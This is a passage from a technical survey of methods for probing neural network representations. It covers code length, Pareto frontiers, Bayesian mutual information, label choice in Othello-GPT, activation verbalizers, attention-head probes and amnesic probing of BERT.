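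Whitney and colleagues also define a version with the true conditional entropy as the target, and they describe it as bounded. But Pimentel and Cotterell prove that it grows without limit if the probe's weights are continuous. More data lets the probe determine its weights more precisely, and each further digit of precision adds bits to the total. Even for a model as simple as a coin with unknown bias, a thousandfold increase in data adds about 5 bits, and this growth never stops. The total stays finite for the hidden subset because the subset is one of finitely many possibilities. It also stays finite if the target is above the best loss the probe can reach, because the probe adds nothing more once it meets the target. The ordinary code length diverges much faster, because every new example adds to the code length whenever some uncertainty about the label remains.

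### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Code length adds a probe's complexity to its errors, measuring both in bits and weighting them equally. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the measured complexity depends on the prior, so a researcher can always choose a prior that makes a given probe look simple. They prefer to keep accuracy and complexity separate and plot one against the other.

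They train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. These probes form the Pareto frontier. They compare frontiers by the area under each one, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. If a frontier consists of one probe with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.5 and another with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.8, the area up to a complexity of 1 is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.52$.

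For linear probes, they measure complexity by the weight matrix's rank or its nuclear norm. The rank is the number of independent directions the probe uses from the representation, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The norm can be added to the training loss as a penalty, and a stronger penalty gives a simpler probe.

For multilayer probes, they measure the capacity to memorize by shuffling the labels of the training data, training a probe of the same design on them and taking its accuracy on that same data. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, so recognizing the word is not enough to predict the label. In a second variant, they also shuffle the words, which prevents the probe from using the structure of real sentences to tell the examples apart.

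BERT compared poorly with simpler representations in part-of-speech tagging. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes trained on one-hot vectors or fastText were more accurate than probes trained on BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. In English, one-hot vectors gave the best results with the simplest probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, gave the best results with more complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which a one-hot vector encodes directly. The comparison may also favor one-hot vectors because the experiment trained their word vectors along with the probe, while the norm measures only the probe's matrix.

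They blame the tasks rather than the measure, because a dictionary that returns the label it has seen for a word already gets most tags right. So they switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the grammatical head of every word in the sentence. The last two columns of the table give the area under the frontier for parsing, with complexity measured using shuffled labels.

| Language | Dictionary, parts of speech | Dictionary, dependency labels | fastText, parsing | BERT, parsing |
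| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 86% | 67% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 86% | 68% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 87% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 72% | 62% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 83% | 58% | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads in four of the five languages, and by a lot in English and Finnish. The exception is Marathi, which has by far the least training data. In English, fastText scores 0.40, barely above the 0.39 for vectors drawn at random for each word, so nearly all of BERT's advantage over random vectors comes with context.

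### Information for a reader with limited data

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell withdrew part of that diagnosis. They argued that tagging had looked too easy because the probes were trained on whole treebanks. With few training examples, tagging is hard, and probe results differ between representations.

Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, describes what a representation is worth to an agent that has seen a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The agent has one belief about how common each tag is and another about the tag given the representation, and it updates both as it sees data. The measure is the difference between their cross-entropies under the true distribution:

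$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

Pimentel and Cotterell set up the agent to start with the same guess whether or not it is given the representation, so the value is zero at $N = 0$. For larger $N$, the value can be positive or negative. It is negative when the agent overfits a handful of examples and predicts worse with the representation than without it.

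The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity. In the example of the 100-bit strings, an agent that solves linear equations gets almost 0 bits from the string after 50 examples. Replacing the string with the label it determines raises this to nearly 1 bit, because the same 50 examples are now more than enough. After a few hundred examples, the agent gets 1 bit from either representation, because it can then compute the label from the string.

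Under standard conditions on the prior, the measure converges to the mutual information as $N$ grows if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution, and to the V-information for that set of beliefs if they don't. So information content and V-information are the endpoints of learning curves, and Pimentel and Cotterell want to know how fast the curve rises. Unlike the two description lengths, the curve settles at a finite value.

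They drew these curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the whole treebank, and chose a probe design at random for each size. The agents were only approximately Bayesian, because they used the single most probable setting of the weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. This amounts to ordinary training with weight decay.

For English parts of speech, ALBERT made information available faster than BERT or the related model RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT and fastText were about equal. Random vectors, one for each word, started far behind fastText and slowly caught up, most visibly in English. The theory predicts this because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the tag.

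For dependency labels, the curves were still rising at the largest dataset size. With very little data, BERT and related models had negative values in English, while fastText had positive ones. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to the size of the contextual vectors, which gives an agent with a weak prior many ways to overfit. FastText would therefore be the better choice for a researcher with a few dozen labelled examples, but not for one with a full treebank. A score at a single dataset size would not show this difference.

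### What recent studies measure

Work from 2025 and 2026 that measures effort mostly uses the online code, which needs only a standard probe and a loop that retrains it. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it because accuracy depends too much on the probe's settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to find phonological features in models of word formation. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to a time series forecasting model and combines it with a control task. To save memory, it trains the probe on a stream of new and replayed examples instead of restarting for each block. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the online code outside probing, to score explanations that highlight parts of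 a model's input.

Older measures remain in use alongside code length. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) reports selectivity, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) computes a form of V-information and directly estimates mutual information. The alternatives to code length seem to have fewer users. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a measure closely related to surplus description length to study fine-tuning, where the network's own weights change. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) discusses the evidence-based approach of Immer and colleagues and objects that a single number for the amount of inductive bias can't show what produces that bias.

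The study of phonological features compares languages and features using a compression score, the uniform code length divided by the actual one. The score corrects for dataset size but not for how common each label is. Suppose a feature has three values, one accounting for 90% of cases and the other two for 5% each. Its entropy is 0.57 bits and the uniform code uses 1.58 bits per label, so a probe that ignored the representation and learned only the label frequencies would score 2.8. If the three values were equally common, the same probe would score 1.

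## Who should choose the reader

Every measure of ease of extraction is defined relative to a reader, and in most studies the researcher picks it. She chooses the probe family for V-information, the prior or the training procedure for code length, and both the probe and the random labels for selectivity. The main objection to measuring ease of extraction is that the score depends on her choices as well as on the network. Information content doesn't have this problem, but it hardly differs between the layers of a transformer. If two researchers choose different readers and reach opposite conclusions about the same layers, the definitions alone can't show which is right.

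### Two layers of ELMo

ELMo's two contextual layers are an example of such a disagreement. Hewitt and Liang probed them for part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, as did Voita and Titov. Higher accuracy, higher selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones) and shorter codes are better.

| Measure | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
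| Accuracy | Linear | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity | Linear | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 97.0% | 1 |
| Selectivity | One hidden layer | 4.5 | 8.8 | 2 |
| Variational code length | Two hidden layers | 85 kbits | 103 kbits | 1 |
| Online code length | Two hidden layers | 96 kbits | 115 kbits | 1 |

The linear probe's accuracy on the real tags is 0.6 points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1, while its accuracy on the random labels drops from 71.2% to 65.2%. Layer 2 therefore has the higher selectivity only because its vectors make individual words harder to recognize.

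Hewitt and Liang think this may also explain layer 1's higher accuracy. Knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its tag, and layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe on layer 1 may rely more on the word itself and less on anything ELMo computed about grammar. Their results are compatible with this, but they only show that words are easier to recognize from layer 1, not that the probe's tag predictions depend on recognizing them.

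Code length does not correct for word identity, so a probe that infers the tag from the word gets full credit. Subtracting the variational code length for the real tags from that for the random labels gives 385 kbits on layer 1 and 509 kbits on layer 2, so the corrected code length also favours layer 2. The two measures disagree because only one of them subtracts a control task, and measuring in bits does not affect the ranking.

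Whether to correct a probe's accuracy for word identity depends on what the researcher wants to know. If she is building a part-of-speech tagger on top of ELMo, the source of the correct answers doesn't matter, and layer 1 is the better choice. If she wants to know what ELMo has learned about grammar beyond the identity of each word, she has a reason to make the correction.

Even then, the ranking of the layers can depend on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results for grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe has higher selectivity on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2), while the probe with one hidden layer has higher selectivity on layer 2 (1.4) than on layer 1 (−1.0). The bilinear result is an exception to their statement that layer 2 is more selective with every probe, for dependencies as well as tags.

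### What each measure ignores

We can describe the role of the reader more exactly by asking which changes to a representation leave a score the same.

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible map, because neither the map nor its inverse can add information.

A linear map can't raise linear V-information, the number of bits that the best linear probe can extract. An invertible linear map leaves it unchanged, because the map's inverse can't raise it either. This also holds for rank-limited linear probes, because multiplying a probe's weights by an invertible matrix doesn't change their rank.

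An invertible nonlinear map can change linear V-information completely. For example, we can replace the two coin tosses $(a, b)$ with $(a, Y)$, where $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$. This map is invertible because $b$ is the exclusive-or of $a$ and $Y$. A linear probe can extract 0 bits about $Y$ from the old pair and 1 bit from the new one. But it can extract 1 bit about $b$ from the old pair and 0 bits from the new one, so the new pair isn't easier to read in general.

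Code length can change even if we only rescale the activations. Suppose the prior $\alpha$ for each weight of a linear probe is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probe needs a weight of $w$, give or take $s$. If $\beta$ is a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the weight costs

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) = \ln\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2 + w^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2} \text{ nats}$$

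If all the activations are divided by 100, the probe's weights must be 100 times larger to make the same predictions, so the $w^2$ term becomes 10,000 times larger. With $\sigma = 1$, a weight of 1 ± 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to encode. After the change, the weight has to be 100 ± 1, which takes about 7,200 bits, even though the lower precision saves 6.6 bits.

In practice, the total code length wouldn't grow by a factor of 10,000, because the probe would end up with smaller weights and worse predictions. But the code length would change, even though the mutual information and the linear V-information would not.

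Voita and Titov don't use a fixed normal prior, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to their results. Their prior favours switching off whole units, including inputs, so the code depends on how the network distributes a property over its activations. If one activation carries the whole property, the probe can drop all the others. Rotating the representation would spread the property over many activations, and the probe would have to keep them.

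A researcher can remove the effect of scale by giving every activation the same variance before training the probe. Many transformers do something similar by normalizing each vector before it enters the next component, so the vector's overall scale makes no difference to that component. The design of these networks is therefore a reason to ignore scale, independent of the researcher's preferences.

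### Naming the property

The researcher also chooses the labels. For networks trained on the board game Othello, this mattered more than the choice of probe. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The network received only the sequence of moves and had to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

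To test whether the network represents the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

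*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Lowest error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
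| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the multilayer probes had done with the old ones.

The reason is another exclusive-or. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if $mp = 1$ and white if $mp = -1$. A linear probe can't compute this product, even if it can read $m$ and $p$ separately, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

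The linear probes for black and white probably learned little more than which squares were empty. In the data of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, about 47% of the squares have a disc on them, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. Both linear probes had error rates close to that.

An unrestricted reader could predict colour and ownership equally well, but a linear reader can extract almost all the information about ownership and less about colour.

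The 2022 result was therefore correct for colour, but it didn't show that the board as a whole lacks a linear representation. A linear probe may fail because the researcher's labels divide up the property differently from the network's representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that "mine" and "yours" are more natural labels for this network because computing the legal moves requires only information about which discs belong to the player to move. A linear probe with these labels succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions.

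Trying different labels is also risky, because any representation makes some labels easy to extract. For example, a researcher could pick a random direction in activation space and label each input by whether its activation along that direction exceeds a threshold. A linear probe could then predict the label perfectly, even though the label would mean nothing. The labels "mine" and "yours" avoid this problem because the rules of the game define them without reference to the activations.

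### Readers with knowledge of their own

An ordinary probe starts with no information about the property and is trained on labelled examples. Some recent methods instead use a language model as the reader. They insert activations from a target model into a second model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. The verbalizer may produce the right answer from facts it learned in its own training rather than from the activations.

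*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two of these methods. Patchscopes inserts the vector of a single token and needs no training if the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts all the vectors of one layer and first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

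Earlier work had tested such methods on simple facts. For instance, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model receives the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
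| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so a high score on this test doesn't require any information from the activations beyond the text itself. The activations contain that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a third model to reconstruct it from one layer's vectors, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This gave an average accuracy of 64%, compared with 61% for LIT on the same layer.

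They then gave the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacked by training only the target on texts about invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. When the names and attributes were all made up, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target had learned the facts. Another version used realistic names and attributes but shuffled them, which broke the usual associations between names and countries. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned.

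The opposite case is more worrying for anyone who wants to use these methods. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up people and gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but Patchscopes averaged 37% over the six attributes and LIT averaged 27%. Whether the target had learned the facts made almost no difference, since the averages were 35% and 24% when both models had been trained on them. Lucky guesses account for part of these scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes is marked correct if any of its many outputs contains the answer.

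Conditional probing with the text as the baseline would be a better test because it measures what information the activations add beyond the text. These experiments can't show that, because the verbalizers received the activations without the text.

These results come from models with 8 billion parameters and mostly from question answering, so the methods may work better in other settings. The results still make the objection to letting researchers choose the reader more serious. A linear probe can memorize its training examples, but a language model used as a reader also brings in everything it learned before the experiment.

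### Copying the reader from the network

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as a network component that reads the representation. In 2020, Pimentel and Valvoda had argued for the most powerful probe available. Under the 2022 proposal, the probe family V is the set of all functions that the component could compute with any weights, and V-information measures how much information the component could extract.

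Alain and Bengio's linear probe is a special case in which the reader has the same form as the network's last layer. If the reader could compute any function, the probe would measure the mutual information between the representation and the property being probed.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to grammar. In a transformer, only the attention heads combine information from different words, so if the network uses the structure of a sentence to decide which words are relevant to each other, an attention head has to be able to read that structure. A head multiplies each word's vector by two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and compares the results for every pair of words:

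$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ determines how strongly word $i$ attends to word $j$. The probe uses the same formula and matrix sizes as the model's own heads, but it starts with random matrices and learns them from sentences with known dependency trees. Such a tree links every word except one, the root, to the word it grammatically depends on.

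To turn attention weights into the probability of a tree $t$, the probe multiplies the weights of all the links in the tree and divides by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

$$q(t \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in t} w_{ij}}{\sum_{t'} \prod_{(i,j) \in t'} w_{ij}}$$

The two-word sentence "Love wins" has two possible trees. In the correct one, "wins" is the root and "love" depends on it. Suppose these two choices have weights of 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.42. If the product for the other tree is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, the correct tree has a probability of $0.42/0.44$, or about 95%, and takes about 0.07 bits to encode. A sentence of 15 words, the average in the English data, has $15^{14}$ possible trees, or about $3 \times 10^{16}$. That is too many to add up one by one, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum of their products quickly through a determinant.

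Pimentel and colleagues estimate that an English sentence holds 31.2 bits of information about its tree. They obtained this figure from the best of 50 more powerful parsers and used it for all three models, reasoning that every contextual representation has the same information content.

| Model | Best layer | Bits an attention head could extract | Share of 31.2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (multilingual) | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
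| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The shares are approximate because the parsers may also have missed some of the information. An attention head could extract far less from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, so training must have made the trees easier for a head to extract. The pattern was the same in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

Researchers who design the probe themselves can restrict it too much. Earlier probes for sentence structure used one matrix for both words in a pair. With $K = Q$, the score for "love" depending on "wins" equals the score for "wins" depending on "love", so only the later steps can determine the direction of the link. A probe with this restriction extracted at most 23 bits from the English representations. A real attention head doesn't have this restriction, so the earlier probes underestimated what it could read.

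The principle still requires a researcher to choose a component, though that choice is easier to justify than the choice of a probe. It also changes what a comparison between layers means. In ELMo, a second LSTM layer reads the vectors of the first, and a softmax over the vocabulary reads the vectors of the second. A researcher following the principle would therefore need an LSTM probe for layer 1 and a linear probe for layer 2. The results would show how much each component could extract from its own input, but not which layer a single reader could extract more from.

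Nor does the principle work equally well for components of every size. Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's measured loss into four parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T \mid R) + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3$$

The first part is the true remaining uncertainty. The error $\epsilon_1$ comes from the limits of the probe family, $\epsilon_2$ from failing to find the best probe in that family, and $\epsilon_3$ from the finite test set. V-information is supposed to include $\epsilon_1$ but not $\epsilon_2$. For a single attention head, $\epsilon_2$ should be small. If the component were as large as all of BERT, the probe family would have almost no limits, so $\epsilon_1$ would be close to zero and the score would mostly reflect how well training went.

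### Readers made from the model itself

Two other methods go further and use most or all of the trained model as the reader. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) had GPT-2 predict the labels itself. They added a new token for each label, gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, and took its next-token prediction as the answer. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix, a sequence of up to 200 artificial tokens placed before the sentence to steer the model towards the task.

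They compared this method with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. For part-of-speech tags, always choosing the most common label is 12.6% accurate.

| Reader | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
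| Prompted GPT-2 | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 19.8 |

(The linear probe used only the last layer, while the other probe used a learned mixture of all layers, so the difference between them isn't due to the hidden layer alone.)

Prompting was the most accurate method on the trained model, but on the random one it was hardly better than always guessing the most common label. It showed the same pattern on named entities, where it scored 93.8% on the trained model and 15.9% on the random one, exactly the score from always guessing the most common label. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that prompting learns much less about the task on its own than a separate probe does.

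Their control task seems to show the opposite. Prompting had the highest accuracy on labels assigned to words at random, and therefore the lowest selectivity. They resolve the conflict by arguing that control tasks are unreliable, since all three methods did much worse on the random labels when GPT-2 had random weights.

When GPT-2 is its own reader, randomizing its weights ruins the reader as well as the representation. With an ordinary probe, randomizing the network changes the representation but leaves the reader's architecture as it was. A low score from a random GPT-2 may therefore mean only that a random transformer can't follow a learned prefix. The trained GPT-2 scored 74.5% on random labels, so with a suitable prefix it can learn many arbitrary labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan acknowledge that the prefix could learn part of the task, and that they don't know why prompting does so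 well on the trained network and so badly on the random one.

A more recent method, V-probing, raises the same issue. (Its V does not refer to V-information.) In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to test whether language models already have the answer to a reasoning problem before they write anything. A plain linear probe is not enough when the correct label depends on several items in the question, so they mark these items with special tokens. They then train a linear classifier on the model's last vector, together with a rank-4 update to the token embeddings, and keep the rest of the model frozen. The low rank limits the number of trainable weights.

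V-probing reached 92.4% accuracy with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest true-or-false version of MuseD, a logic task. Guessing gives 50%, and the same method gave 51.7% with a randomly initialized model. On the hardest version of a puzzle task, V-probing reached only 60.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 52.2% with the random model.

Zhang and colleagues say that the random model never clearly beats guessing, and they take this as evidence that the information comes from the trained model and not from the probe. This is true for most of their tasks, but on the multiple-choice version of MuseD the random model scored between 35% and 57%, well above the 25% for guessing. The probe can evidently learn part of this task by itself, although the trained model did much better, with 89% to 100%.

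They also describe V-probing as nearly linear. Its classifier is linear, but the updated embeddings pass through every layer of the network before reaching it, so the method can use all the nonlinear computation in between. Updating the embeddings also changes the representation the method is supposed to measure. V-probing therefore measures what the model can compute about a specially marked question, rather than what a simple reader can extract from the vector the model would normally produce.

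Both methods still leave choices to the researcher. In prompting, she chooses the wording of the input and the length of the prefix, and in V-probing, which items to mark and how large the update may be. The advantage of copying a single component is that the representation stays fixed and the network's architecture limits what the reader can do with it.

### What "could extract" leaves open

An attention head with the right weights could extract 28.0 bits about an English sentence's tree from BERT's seventh layer. BERT's own heads have different weights, learned by predicting missing words. Pimentel and colleagues therefore put the attention weights of BERT's frozen heads directly into the formula for trees. They measured the share of words that the resulting tree linked correctly, and no head came close to the trained probe. The same was true in the other three languages.

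So 28.0 bits is an upper limit for a single head's attention weights. BERT's heads may extract anything from nothing up to that limit. Pimentel and colleagues leave open how close the heads come to it, though they consider the amount a model actually extracts more interesting than the limit.

The frozen heads don't prove that BERT doesn't use grammar either. Each head might track only some kinds of link, such as the one between a verb and its object, so that the tree is spread over many heads and no single head matches it. BERT might also use a different analysis of the sentence than the treebank's. The Othello network shows that a reader can miss a property almost completely because the labels divide it up in the wrong way.

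Reasoning models also show a gap between what a reader could extract and what the model does. In 10 of 16 versions of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues' probe was right more often than the model's own written answers. Further training improved those answers by up to 54 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics test, while the probe's accuracy before the model had written anything rose by at most 12. However, the two scores don't measure the same vector, because the models could write long chains of reasoning before answering, and with each new token they could compute something that the first representation did not make easy to read.

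## Which quantity tracks what the model uses

Neither information content nor ease of extraction can show whether a network uses a property. For example, an attention head could extract 28 bits about a sentence's grammar from BERT's seventh layer even if BERT's own heads extract none of them. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers remove or change the information about it in the representation, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the output before and after. If the network uses the property, the output should change as expected for that property.

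To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can erase the directions a probe found, add a direction that pushes the representation towards one value of the property (steering), or swap in the vector from a different input (activation patching). All three also change the representation in ways unrelated to the property, so the test needs a control that makes a random change of the same size.

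Dahiya and Blondin (2026) show what such a control can reveal in *Copying Before Suppression*. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scores "John" higher. When they replaced the vector at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had a third name there, the score for "Mary" rose by 0.953 relative to "John". But a random vector of the same length as the original raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from destroying the old vector rather than from the name in the new one.

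### Properties that were useless in training

The simplest evidence that extraction doesn't imply use needs no intervention. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

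They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help to tell the three answers apart. They trained one network on these pairs and a second on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their designs, an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

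| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varies | Random word vectors, property constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Whether the property varied in training made almost no difference. Starting the network from pretrained word vectors mattered much more. These vectors already carry a lot of information about tense and number. The probe could not have memorized the tense of individual verbs, because no verb appeared in both its training and test sentences.

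Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial strings of the letters a, b and c. The network had to determine whether two strings start with the same letter, and half of the strings had a "c" inserted at a random position after the first letter. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller vectors, which suggests that these networks keep less of the information the task doesn't require.

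The sentence experiment has a small flaw. The parser that sorted the sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably slipped through. The experiment also shows only that tense was useless during training. A useless property can still affect a network's output by accident, and nobody changed the tense information in these networks to see whether their answers would change.

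### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the property and then deletes the directions it relies on. For a single direction $w$, the new vector is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

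If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $w$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, and $w$ no longer separates this vector from any other projected vector. A new classifier may still predict the property from the remaining directions, so the procedure repeats until a linear classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

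They applied this to BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time with its representations intact. The last two columns give its accuracy after each kind of removal.

| Property | Linear probe | Most common label | Directions removed | After random removal | After erasing the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
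| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe can easily find phrase boundaries, yet erasing them slightly improved the model's performance. Erasing the coarse tags lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The random-direction control is nearly useless for dependency labels, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions severely degrades the model.

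Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with the damage from removing a property. The rank correlation is only about 0.09 in size, but it depends on how one scores the probes. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because 86% of words get the same label. If we score each probe by how much more accurate it is than always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the damage is 0.77. Also subtracting the damage from random removal lowers it to 0.52. With only six properties, none of these figures is reliably different from zero. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that a decodable property can be unused at a given point.

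Even that counterexample depends on whether the word being predicted is visible. BERT learned to predict hidden words, and copying a visible word hardly requires information about where a phrase ends. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal, so phrase boundaries seem to matter a little when the word is hidden.

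The study's most convincing evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information is the kind of mistakes it made after the coarse tags were erased, which are those a model should make if it can no longer distinguish parts of speech. With the word hidden, the erasure cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In place of "and", "of" and "a", BERT predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Of 12,700 predictions for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, 200 were nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 were afterwards.

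The damage also peaked in different layers from the probe's accuracy. When the word was unmasked, a probe predicted the coarse tags with more than 80% accuracy in every layer of BERT, but erasing them did the most damage in layer 11, with a drop of 41 points.

### Removing too much and too little

INLP can remove far more than the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer methods that target the differences between the labels' average vectors. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than INLP. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, that means there is no evidence that the model uses the property. Random removal never did more damage than either of the newer methods.

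A short calculation shows why the averages are the right target for a linear reader. Let $\mu_t$ be the average vector of the words with tag $t$, and let $\ell_t(s)$ be the cost in bits of tag $t$ when the probe's scores are $s$. This cost is convex, so averaging the vectors within each tag can only lower it. If erasure has made all the averages equal to the same $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_T(Ah+b)] \;\ge\; \sum_t p(t)\,\ell_t(A\mu_t+b) \;=\; \sum_t p(t)\,\ell_t(A\mu+b) \;\ge\; H(T)$$

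The last step holds because the probe now gives the same probabilities for every word, and no fixed set of probabilities can have an expected log loss below the entropy. The linear V-information is therefore zero. With $k$ tags, making the averages equal requires removing at most $k-1$ directions, so 41 dependency labels require removing at most 40, not 738.

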